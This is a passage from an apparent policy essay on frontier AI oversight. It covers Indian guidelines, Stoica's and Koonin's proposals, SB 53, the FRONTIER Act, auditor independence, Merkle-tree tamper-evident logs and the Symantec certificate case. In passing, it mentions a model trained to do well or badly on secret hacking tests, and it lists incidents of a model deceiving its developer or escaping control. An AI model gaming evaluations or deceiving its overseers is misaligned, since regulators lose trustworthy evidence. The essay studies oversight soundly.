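Matthan and iSPIRT's co-founder Sharad Sharma later sat on the government committee that drafted the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee advised regulators to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless they were necessary. It supported techno-legal measures to supplement other rules, but observed that DEPA's version for AI training can do little about a model's effects once training is over. To guard against loss of control, it recommended audit trails, human checks at critical points, and automatic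 circuit breakers where people would be too slow. That December, the office of the government's principal scientific adviser held a roundtable with iSPIRT on the techno-legal approach, according to New Kerala's *India ready to adopt techno-legal approach to AI governance*.

The committee also wanted companies to report AI incidents without the threat of penalties, an idea Matthan had praised in the earlier report. Companies will probably disclose more if nobody can use the disclosure against them. But Sanyal and colleagues' proposal depends on records that expose people to liability, since otherwise developers have no personal stake in what their systems do. One set of records can hardly serve both purposes, because a developer who expects a prosecutor to read the log has a reason to put less in it.

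### Criminals, drivers and doctors

A possible compromise is a safe harbour, which would shield companies that monitor their systems in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly. Stoica's Fortune commentary, *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), includes one in a broader plan for continuous oversight. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. Stoica co-founded and chairs Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, and Databricks and Anyscale, which sell software for building and running AI systems. Stoica also co-founded the analytics company Conviva. Arena in particular might gain from a rule that required continuous evaluation.

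Stoica argues that regulators certifying a system can't predict what it will do with tools that don't exist yet. Stoica therefore proposes that assessors independent of the developer keep evaluating how systems behave in real use. Obligations would increase with a system's impact, its autonomy and the number of people exposed to it. Unlike iSPIRT, Stoica proposes no particular kind of record, and doesn't specify who the assessors would be or what they could order a company to do.

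Stoica would keep testing and certification before release as a "baseline". This is hard to reconcile with another of Stoica's principles, that conduct illegal for a human should stay illegal when AI carries it out or enables it, and that regulation should go no further. The law doesn't forbid people in general from releasing an uncertified model, so compulsory certification, even as a baseline, would go further than this principle allows.

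The commentary's main comparison, set out in its title, is with criminal law, which punishes people only after they commit a crime, even though everybody is capable of one. Stoica thinks AI should be treated the same way, and the comparison has some merit. Knowing how to pick a lock doesn't make someone a burglar, and a model that can find weaknesses in software may be used to help people repair them.

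But holding back a model is very different from imprisoning a person. The company loses revenue and its customers lose a useful product. This is closer to refusing a licence, which societies do all the time. Stoica mentions driving and medicine as activities that people regulate through "baseline qualifications" and rules about harm. A new driver has to pass a test before driving alone, and a doctor needs years of training and a licence before treating patients. Licensing authorities can't foresee every road or every patient, but they test anyway because waiting for the first death would be worse.

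These licences cover particular activities, and nobody needs one to be intelligent, which partly defends Stoica's position. The comparison would support licensing the maintenance assistant more readily than the general model it is built on. It is weaker for the most dangerous abilities, because many countries restrict who may hold explosives or certain pathogens even when the holder has done nothing wrong.

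Driving examiners also have long experience of how people who pass the test go on to drive, but there is no such experience with a new model. That weakens the case both for trusting a test and for treating an untested model like an ordinary citizen. A dangerous driver is one person in one car, while a hosted model may be working for millions of customers at once, and a fault in it may expose them all on the same day.

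Punishment also works differently for AI. The threat of prison deters people partly because they fear it and it usually falls on the offender. If a model does something harmful, any punishment falls on the developer, the operator or the user. That can make them more careful, but only if they could have prevented the harm and have something to lose. The attacker in the hospital case gave a false name and may expect never to face a court.

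### Government access without approval

Koonin (2026), a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues against approval on different grounds in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution. Koonin thinks safety tests as a condition of release are "unlikely to be effective" because the risks are so broad, people can use a model in so many ways, and development is so fast. Under this proposal, developers would instead keep detailed internal records of their models' capabilities, the results of tests and simulated attacks, and any incidents, which a government body could read in confidence.

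Koonin worries more about jurisdiction. Training an AI model leaves no physical trace like a uranium plant's, the methods are public, and a laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its weights. According to Koonin, a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". That may be true of modest models, but the most capable ones need far more chips and money, so for now governments can find the companies that make them. The objection also applies equally to records, since a laboratory that escapes an approval rule by moving abroad also escapes a duty to open its files. iSPIRT concedes the same gap for people outside the AI Chain.

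A duty to keep records is less likely than pre-release approval to delay useful products, and Koonin expects doctors, farmers and others who benefit from AI to resist anything that holds it back for long. But Koonin warns that documentation rules can turn into "compliance theater", in which companies produce paperwork without improving safety.

To avoid that, Koonin wants the government body to work like a bank examiner, in continuous contact with developers and able to require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis. Such an examiner would have considerable power over releases. If it had read in February that the model later used by the hospital attacker was good at intrusion, and had told the developer to deal with that first, the developer would have had to postpone the March release.

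## The case for combining the two, and the rules that do so now

Koonin's bank examiner would combine records with some power over releases, and several governments have also combined approval before release with audit trails. In the usual version, developers design their own safeguards and disclose evidence that the safeguards work, which outsiders may check. Some versions also let an official stop a model if the evidence is bad enough.

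### Trust but verify

Combining the two approaches has its own rationale beyond compromise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* set it out in June 2025 under the slogan "trust but verify", and California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, a few months later. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called the law a blueprint for transparency rules that generate evidence.

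Evidence matters so much here because legislators face an "evidence dilemma", as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call it in their November 2026 guide to putting SB 53 into practice. AI changes so quickly that acting now may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues conclude that a law should first produce evidence about the risks for later laws to use. SB 53 leaves companies to manage the risks because they have much of the expertise.

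If frontier models turn out to be less dangerous than Sexton fears, this approach will have done little harm, since no useful product had to wait for a licence. If they are as dangerous, the government will already have reports and staff who know how to read them. But the argument holds only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe and somebody can then act on it. SB 53 gives no official the power to hold back a model, so if a developer's disclosures were alarming, California would have to pass another law or persuade the company to wait.

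Singer, Ziosi and colleagues agree that California should build on SB 53. They want the state to expand outside testing, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own research. They also expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its deployment. That is close to approval before release, so "trust but verify" may be a step toward licensing.

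A more awkward problem is that developers write the rules they have to follow. Suppose one company promises to stop work on any model that scores above a stated level on a hacking test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". The state can show that the first company broke its promise, but the second promise is so vague that the company can hardly break it. A law that punishes companies for departing from their published policies therefore gives them a reason to publish vague ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these policies among the choices California still has to make.

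### Regulating companies instead of models

Any of these laws also has to define whom it covers. Most proposals base coverage on the computing power used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that lawmakers should base it on the company instead, for example by covering any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. They estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems.

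Their main example of the alternative is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its supporters admitted that this threshold was only a rough measure of danger, and it soon became a worse one. OpenAI's o1 was better than earlier models at mathematics and coding largely because it had learned to reason before answering, and it improved further with more time to reason. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

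Even counting the operations is difficult. Developers once used about 1% of their training computation on post-training, but by mid-2025 observers put the share at 10 to 20%. To take invented numbers, suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and post-training makes up 15% of the total. The total is then about 1.06 × 10^26, just over SB 1047's threshold of 10^26. If 40% of the post-training went on failed experiments and the developer leaves those out, the total drops to just under the threshold and the law no longer applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about computation used to generate artificial training data and about models that keep learning after release, and different states could answer these questions differently.

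Spending isn't simple to measure either. A company like Google uses the same engineers and chips for several purposes, and its accountants would have to decide how much of the cost was AI research. But companies already keep accounts, and few could hide a billion dollars of spending by redefining a training run.

The stronger argument for regulating companies is that many of the dangers don't come from one identifiable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the theft of research secrets and sabotage by a company's own staff. A rule about the company can also cover the exploratory models that Anthropic and others train without intending to release them. The main weakness of such a rule, as with Anthropic's thresholds, is that it can miss a small laboratory that builds something dangerous cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and uses still have a role. They also leave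 open how strict the duties should be, so a legislature could use their threshold for a licensing law as easily as for a reporting law.

### What the present rules require

None of the American rules in the table below makes a developer wait for an official's approval.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Before release | After release | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | No official; the state can seek fines |
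| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Report incidents within 72 hours | No official; the state can seek fines |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted | Meet transparency and safety framework rules | Report incidents | No approval required |
| EU AI Act | In force in stages | Test the most capable models and reduce their risks | Report serious incidents and keep managing risks | European Commission |
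| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Offer the government up to 30 days' access | Nothing compulsory | Nobody, under the order itself |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, voluntary | No test or waiting period | Internal controls, an outside auditor and board review | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, referred to committees in July | Publish a transparency report; larger developers also need a safety framework | Report incidents within 72 hours; larger developers face audits | Secretary of Commerce |

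The three state laws all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Although SB 53 emphasizes publication, it also covers steps before release. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a developer's framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, as well as the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. But the developer conducts the review and decides what to do if the results are bad.

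The EU AI Act has separate rules for applications and general-purpose models. It bans a few applications and requires those it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, to pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale. In most cases the company that makes the product carries out this assessment itself. Developers of general-purpose models must provide documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers don't need a licence, but the European Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act is the only enacted law in the table that lets an official take a frontier model off the market.

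The US federal government has so far preferred agreements to laws. It announced the accord alongside another executive order, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the announcement (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The six signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but the accord set no dates.

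The deadlines came in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors therefore start work a month before the companies must have standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

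### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has a more ambitious combination before it in the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. The bill went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' midterm victory could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though it won't end the patchwork of state laws.

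The bill places more duties on larger developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the day of release and must report critical safety incidents. A developer that has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million must also publish a safety framework and have an annual audit. If its spending reaches $10 billion and its revenue exceeds $5 billion, it must also hire an independent verification organisation.

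The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, and the verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. This addresses the problem of vague promises, because a company that followed a useless policy would pass the audit but should fail the verification. The government would also set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the law passing.

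Verifiers must apply a less reassuring standard. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially those who would suffer the disaster without sharing much of the gain. The bill leaves the initial judgement to a private firm.

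No release has to wait for the verifier. The verifier reports at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress an unfavorable draft before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must issue a further report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. Even so, a model could be on the market for up to six months before a regular report covered it.

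A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. These powers cover unreleased models, which a licence for release would not. They would do little to control open weights, because an order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them, but not an unconnected person who has already downloaded a copy.

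The bill also tries to prevent political misuse. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order, which might rule out another improvised order like the one against Fable 5. But an administration could try to get around this by giving a different reason. The Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the department had already published relevant methods, so an administration that hadn't published any could act without an assessment.

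Under the bill, even the largest companies have to apply the framework only to models above 10^26 operations, so a small and very capable model like o1-mini could fall outside it. The bill's sponsors adopted Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of sorting companies by spending but kept the computing threshold that the two had criticised. The government can raise that threshold by regulation but cannot lower it. If dangerous models come to need less computing power, as Anthropic expects, officials would have to go back to Congress to cover them.

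Much of the invented hospital case would still fall outside the bill. In March the developer would publish its risk assessments and could release the model the same day. The software company that added a network scanner in April would have no duties unless it had trained a frontier model itself. The May update would require a new report only if it counted as a "substantial modification", meaning that the developer had significantly changed how it deploys the model and the change called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Adding a feature or publishing the weights can qualify. Whether making a model more persistent qualifies would depend on criteria the government hasn't written yet.

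In June, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the break-in. The 72-hour rule covers theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control, a model deceiving its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for harm is the same as in Anthropic's leaked draft, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the break-in probably wouldn't reach it. The model also didn't escape anyone's control, since it did what its user told it to. The separate 24-hour duty to alert the police applies only to incidents that meet one of these definitions. The bill's incident reports would therefore help with disasters and escapes, but a steady rise in smaller attacks could go unreported.

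For the developers it covers, the bill would replace much of what the states require. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. Companies would have one set of rules, but states could not try stricter ones if those rules proved too weak.

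### Who checks the checkers

Executive Order 14409 gives the National Security Agency (NSA) unusual discretion. The order invites developers to share "covered frontier models" early, and whether a model is covered depends on how well it performs in classified tests of its hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. When the Federation published this criticism in October, the order gave no public definition of a covered model, and there were no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access.

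There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed description of the tests could help attackers, and a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. A wrong decision also does less damage because the scheme is voluntary. But if the NSA overlooked a dangerous model, people outside government might not find out until someone misused it.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation admits that another assessor would take time and resources but considers the burden manageable.

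Time may be harder to find than money. The government gets a model for at most 30 days, so any time a centre spends on it shortens the NSA's turn unless the two work alongside each other. The centres would also be only partly independent, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They would be well placed to catch technical errors but less well placed to resist pressure from above.

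The Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what a company does. This seems to require less work and to be easier to defend. Officials would spend some weeks drafting the criteria and consulting the security agencies, and a company the government turned down could at least ask which criterion it had failed. Publishing the criteria wouldn't reveal anything about the tests.

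Private auditors, like private verifiers, depend on developers for their fees. The accord has six signatories, so an auditor that offends one may lose a sixth of that market. The FRONTIER Act would forbid auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and would ban payments that depend on the audit's result. Those rules address the crudest conflicts, but a developer could still pay a strict auditor in full and hire a more lenient one the next year.

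The bill also lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets. These limits are understandable when a stolen file could be worth billions, but they make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's work later.

Verifiers would face tougher controls. They would have to prove they were independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and the government would write detailed rules on conflicts of interest. They would lose the licence if a model they had passed turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored them. The government could also order an extra assessment to see whether somebody else reached the same findings. Such repeat assessments are probably the bill's best check on verifiers, though they mean paying for the work twice and giving a second team access to the developer's secrets.

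However, the bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that it was caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct rather than carelessness. This protection is probably there because few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it removes a strong incentive to be careful, and losing a licence is a mild penalty for contributing to a catastrophe. Congress could instead cap verifiers' liability and require them to insure against it. Developers would then pay higher fees, and insurers would have their own reason to examine the verifiers' methods closely.

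Anthropic's suggestion of assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would do more than any of these rules to stop a developer from shopping for a friendly evaluator. It would work best with a large pool of qualified firms, which doesn't exist yet. If there were only three, a developer would soon know all of them well. Changing firms often would also mean paying each new team to learn how the company works. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they have remained.

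The shortage of experts makes all of this harder. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose that one of their guide's 13 writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, who advised them, is now at OpenAI. They had finished their work on the guide before moving, and nothing suggests that it was biased. But few people can judge a frontier model, and many of them will at some point work for a company that makes one. A waiting period between such jobs would reduce the conflicts, but it would also keep some of the best-qualified people out of public service.

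## Can a log be protected from later alteration?

Auditors and prosecutors usually have to work from records that the developer keeps. In the invented hospital case, the log of the March release is stored on the developer's machines, and an administrator could edit the file in June to remove the executive's waiver. Nobody can prevent this while the developer controls the disks, but cryptography can make the log tamper-evident, as Ojewale and colleagues require.

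### From fingerprints to proofs

A hash function turns any piece of data, however long, into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

The simplest protected log is a hash chain. The operator hashes the first entry, then hashes the result together with the second entry, and so on. Each hash depends on everything before it, so anyone who has kept the latest hash can detect a change to any earlier entry. If no outsider has kept a hash, the operator can rewrite an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain.

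Checking a chain is also slow, because an auditor confirming one old entry has to work through every entry after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that this could take 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events, whereas their own design needed about 3 KB.

It uses a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until only one hash, the root, is left. The example below has eight entries, and entry 3 is the March waiver. The numbers are invented, and a toy rule replaces the real hash function so that the sums are easy to do by hand. The rule multiplies the left number in each pair by 3 and the right number by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits.

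| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 14, 26, 35, 81, 27, 90, 48, 53 |
| Pairs | 24, 72, 11, 15 |
| Groups of four | 76, 38 |
| Root | 94 |

The first pair, for example, gives 3 × 14 + 7 × 26 = 224, which becomes 24. The operator signs the root with a private key and gives outsiders the signed root and the number of entries. The signature commits the operator to the whole log as it stood at that moment.

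Suppose an auditor holds the signed root, 94, and the developer later produces the waiver. The auditor hashes the waiver and gets 35. To prove that it is in the log, the developer supplies three more hashes: 81, 24 and 38. The auditor combines 35 with 81 to get 72, then 24 with 72 to get 76, then 76 with 38 to get 94, which matches the root. If the developer had softened the waiver's wording and its hash had become 36, the same steps would have given 75, 97 and finally 57. (A forger could easily beat the toy rule by supplying different numbers, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.)

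This inclusion proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in size. A log of eight entries needs three hashes because 8 = 2^3, and a log of a billion entries needs about 30 because a billion is slightly less than 2^30. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes. With a hash chain of a billion entries, the auditor would need half a billion hashes on average, or about 16 GB.

A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the log. Suppose that when the log had six entries, the auditor saved its root, 05, which came from combining 76 with 11. The developer now supplies 76, 11 and 15. The auditor combines 76 with 11 again and gets the old root, then combines 11 with 15 to get 38, and 76 with 38 to get the new root, 94. The same 76 and 11 went into both roots, so the first six entries haven't changed. Under the rules for website certificates in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's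 *RFC 9162*, such a proof needs at most 31 hashes for a billion entries.

These proofs protect a log only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers. Auditors can save effort by checking a random sample. If they check 1% of roots, for example, an operator who tampers once has a 99% chance of escaping detection, but one who tampers 300 times has only about a 5% chance. Random checks can therefore catch repeated tampering but will probably miss a single deleted waiver, which an investigator would have to look for specifically.

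### How browsers punished Symantec

The best evidence that such logs can lead to penalties comes from website certificates, the precedent iSPIRT cites for its AI Chain. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. A browser that trusts an authority normally accepts its certificates for any site, so one careless authority could help an impostor pose as Google or a bank.

Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs that use Merkle trees. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack this timestamp. Anyone, including site owners, can watch the logs for improperly issued certificates. Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not prevent bad certificates and that detecting them depends on people watching the logs.

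On September 14, 2015, one of Symantec's brands issued a pre-certificate, an advance version of a certificate, for google.com without a request from Google. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in the logs. The pre-certificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day. Chrome had begun requiring authorities to log this class of certificate that January.

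Symantec investigated using its internal records and reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the site owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more that Symantec had missed, using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec found a further 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

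In January 2017 the independent researcher Andrew Ayer searched the logs and found about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities, containing words such as "test" or "example". Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean partner, according to its account in *Issue T*. By March, Google put the number of improperly issued certificates at 30,000 or more. That figure seems to include every certificate issued by four Symantec partners whose checks Google no longer trusted. *CA/Symantec Issues*, Mozilla's record of the affair, lists only the 127 as confirmed.

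Several browser makers agreed to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set October 2018 as the date when Chrome would reject all certificates from Symantec's old system, with a few exceptions. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the full-page error that visitors would see on a site still using one. Before the ban began, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million in cash and a stake of roughly 30% in DigiCert (Symantec, 2017).

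The threat was credible because the browser makers could carry it out themselves, without a court or a new law, and had banned authorities before. Few sites would pay for a certificate that browsers reject, and site owners could buy replacements elsewhere. It also helped that the browser makers acted together, since Google worried that if only one browser rejected an authority, users would blame that browser.

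Symantec's size still delayed its penalty. It had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in January 2015, and its certificates accounted for 42% of Firefox's checks. An immediate ban would have broken a large part of the web, so the full penalty didn't come until three years after Google found the first certificate. Some site owners complained that they were suffering for Symantec's mistakes. A large AI developer whose customers can't easily switch might expect a similar delay.

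AI has no obvious equivalent of the browser makers. Cloud companies might refuse to host a model whose developer kept no proper log, or hospitals might refuse to buy services built on such a model. Neither could do much about a model running on private hardware, and iSPIRT's AI Chain has the same gap.

Ayer could search for suspicious certificates because the logs are public, but an AI developer's log would contain customers' data and trade secrets. The developer would probably publish only the roots. These would help outsiders detect alterations, but only auditors with access to the entries could notice a suspicious one.

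A public log can still go unread. From February 2024 to August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company learned of them from outside reports. Cloudflare runs certificate logs itself, but it admitted that it had failed to monitor properly for such certificates, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. The damage was probably limited because Chrome, Firefox and Apple didn't trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did.

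### Two versions and stolen keys

An operator can keep two versions of a log and show each to a different reader. In the toy example, the developer could give the regulator the root 94, which covers the real waiver, and give the hospital's lawyers the root 57, which covers the softened one. Every proof would work for the person who received it. The two readers would discover the fraud only if they compared roots. The developer's signatures on two different roots for the same eight entries would then be strong evidence against it.

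Laurie and colleagues leave this comparison out of their design and conclude that people have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They reduce the risk by having websites present timestamps from several logs, so that a dishonest authority would need help from more than one operator. Crosby and Wallach suggest passing roots among auditors or publishing them where everyone sees the same one, such as in a newspaper.

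A simple remedy for AI would be an independent witness that receives each new root, checks the consistency proof and adds its own signature. With a billion entries, a root, a signature and 31 hashes come to about 1.1 KB, so hourly checks would take less than 10 MB a year. The main expense would be paying somebody trustworthy to run the service for many years. The developer could still change new entries for up to an hour before the witness received a root, but more frequent checks would shorten that gap.

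Signing keys are another weak point. A thief who has the operator's key can sign an entirely invented history, and so can a dishonest developer using its own key. A witness helps here too, because once an outsider has saved a root, any change to the entries under it can be detected. The thief or developer can still add false entries afterwards.

The developer can make theft harder by keeping the key in special hardware that signs data without revealing the key. It can also limit the damage from a theft by replacing the key regularly and announcing any theft at once. The hardware is a minor cost for a company that spends billions on chips. The procedures are harder, because after a theft someone must decide which old signatures are still valid. Independent timestamps would help show which signatures were made before the theft. Without them, every signature made with the stolen key becomes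 doubtful.

### A crash before the record is safe

A computer can also lose a record before storing it. Programs usually hand new data to the operating system, which holds it briefly in memory before writing it to disk. If an AI service answers a request and the power fails during that interval, the record of the answer is lost. Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that the service must either wait for the disk or accept that a crash may erase some evidence, and that no cryptographic proof can avoid this choice.

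Beshane, an independent researcher, built a prototype that illustrates the choice. It uses a fixed rule to decide what to do with each request, such as allow or block it, and records the decision. In the hospital case, the software company could have run a checker like this in front of its network scanner.

The prototype gives each decision the next number in sequence, adds a record to the log and returns a signed receipt. The operator chooses among three modes. In the fastest, buffered mode, the receipt marks the record as not yet durable, meaning it might not survive a crash. In the two slower modes, the prototype instructs the disk to save the record before issuing a receipt that marks it as durable. The log holds hashes of the requests instead of their text, but somebody could still guess a short or predictable item and check the guess against its hash.

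If a write fails, the prototype stops instead of moving on to the next record number. After a restart, it discards a half-written final record, but it does not continue if a complete record is damaged or a number is missing. It later groups records into Merkle trees with signed roots, and each root is linked to the previous one.

Beshane measured the overhead on a single Apple M4 Pro computer, with four processing threads and 2,048-byte requests. Each figure is the median of 20 runs.

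| Mode | Typical delay per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check only, no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered record | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Saved to disk (data only) | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Saved to disk (full) | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made the system more than 100 times slower. Most users would hardly notice an extra 16 milliseconds before a chatbot's answer, but 240 requests a second is very few for a popular service. Adding threads didn't help, because all records had to join one queue to keep their order. With eight threads, the number of requests per second stayed about the same and the typical delay doubled to 32 milliseconds.

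Building and signing a Merkle tree for 100,000 records was fast by comparison, taking 97 milliseconds in total. Checking an inclusion proof took about four microseconds.

At these speeds, a hypothetical service with 24,000 requests a second would need about 100 separate logs, and investigators would have to work out the order of events across them. Saving many records to disk at once, as databases often do, would probably take much less time per record, but Beshane tested only saving them one at a time. A developer could also reserve the slow mode for risky actions, such as scanning a network, and use the fast mode for ordinary conversation.

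These measurements cover one machine applying one simple rule, with no network or AI model. Beshane acknowledges these limits and also reports that an earlier version of the prototype failed to reproduce the performance claimed for it. A more important limitation for the hospital is that a record on one disk survives a power cut but not the loss of the disk or an intruder who wipes it. Protecting against either requires a copy on another machine, preferably one that someone else controls. This adds storage costs, and further delay if the service waits for the copy to finish.

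### Missing and false entries

Numbering the entries exposes deletions, but no proof can reveal an event that nobody logged. If the developer's staff ran the model through a connection that bypassed the log, every root and proof would still be valid. Beshane's design doesn't cover this bypass.

The best remedy is to make the action depend on the record, as browsers do when they refuse unlogged certificates. A hosted service could hold back each answer until it had a receipt from the log. The service would then stop whenever the log did, so the developer would need backup logging systems. Inspectors would also have to check periodically that no other route to the model existed, which is skilled and intrusive work.

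Receipts held by outsiders can also help. A customer who has kept one can demand the matching record, and an operator who can't produce it has to explain why. But this only works for people who, unlike the June attacker, want the record to exist.

False entries are the hardest problem, because an unaltered record may never have been true. If the executive's March entry described a test that never happened, a Merkle tree would prove that the statement was in the log in March and that nobody had changed it since. This helps because the executive can't later replace the statement with a more careful one, and a prosecutor who shows that it was false can also show when it was made. But the proof doesn't show whether the test took place. Beshane's prototype has the same limit, since it accepts whatever name, time and model version the calling program gives it.

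Records can go wrong without any tampering, as happened with Symantec's partners. CrossCert's staff overrode warnings in Symantec's issuing system, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the logs of those overrides. For some certificates, CrossCert's notes of its telephone checks were so incomplete that nobody could tell whether it had made the checks properly. Mozilla also criticises Symantec for judging its other partners' work from the partners' own logs, which might have been unreliable too.

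Outside audits were supposed to catch such failures. Symantec said that CrossCert's auditor had missed some of them, and only in 2017 did Symantec discover that CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money. A thorough audit costs more because the auditor has to look beyond the company's records. An auditor checking whether the March test took place, for example, could ask to see the raw output, question the engineers separately, or compare the developer's entry with a cloud company's bill for the computing time.

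## Does matching records expose false ones? Evidence from value added tax

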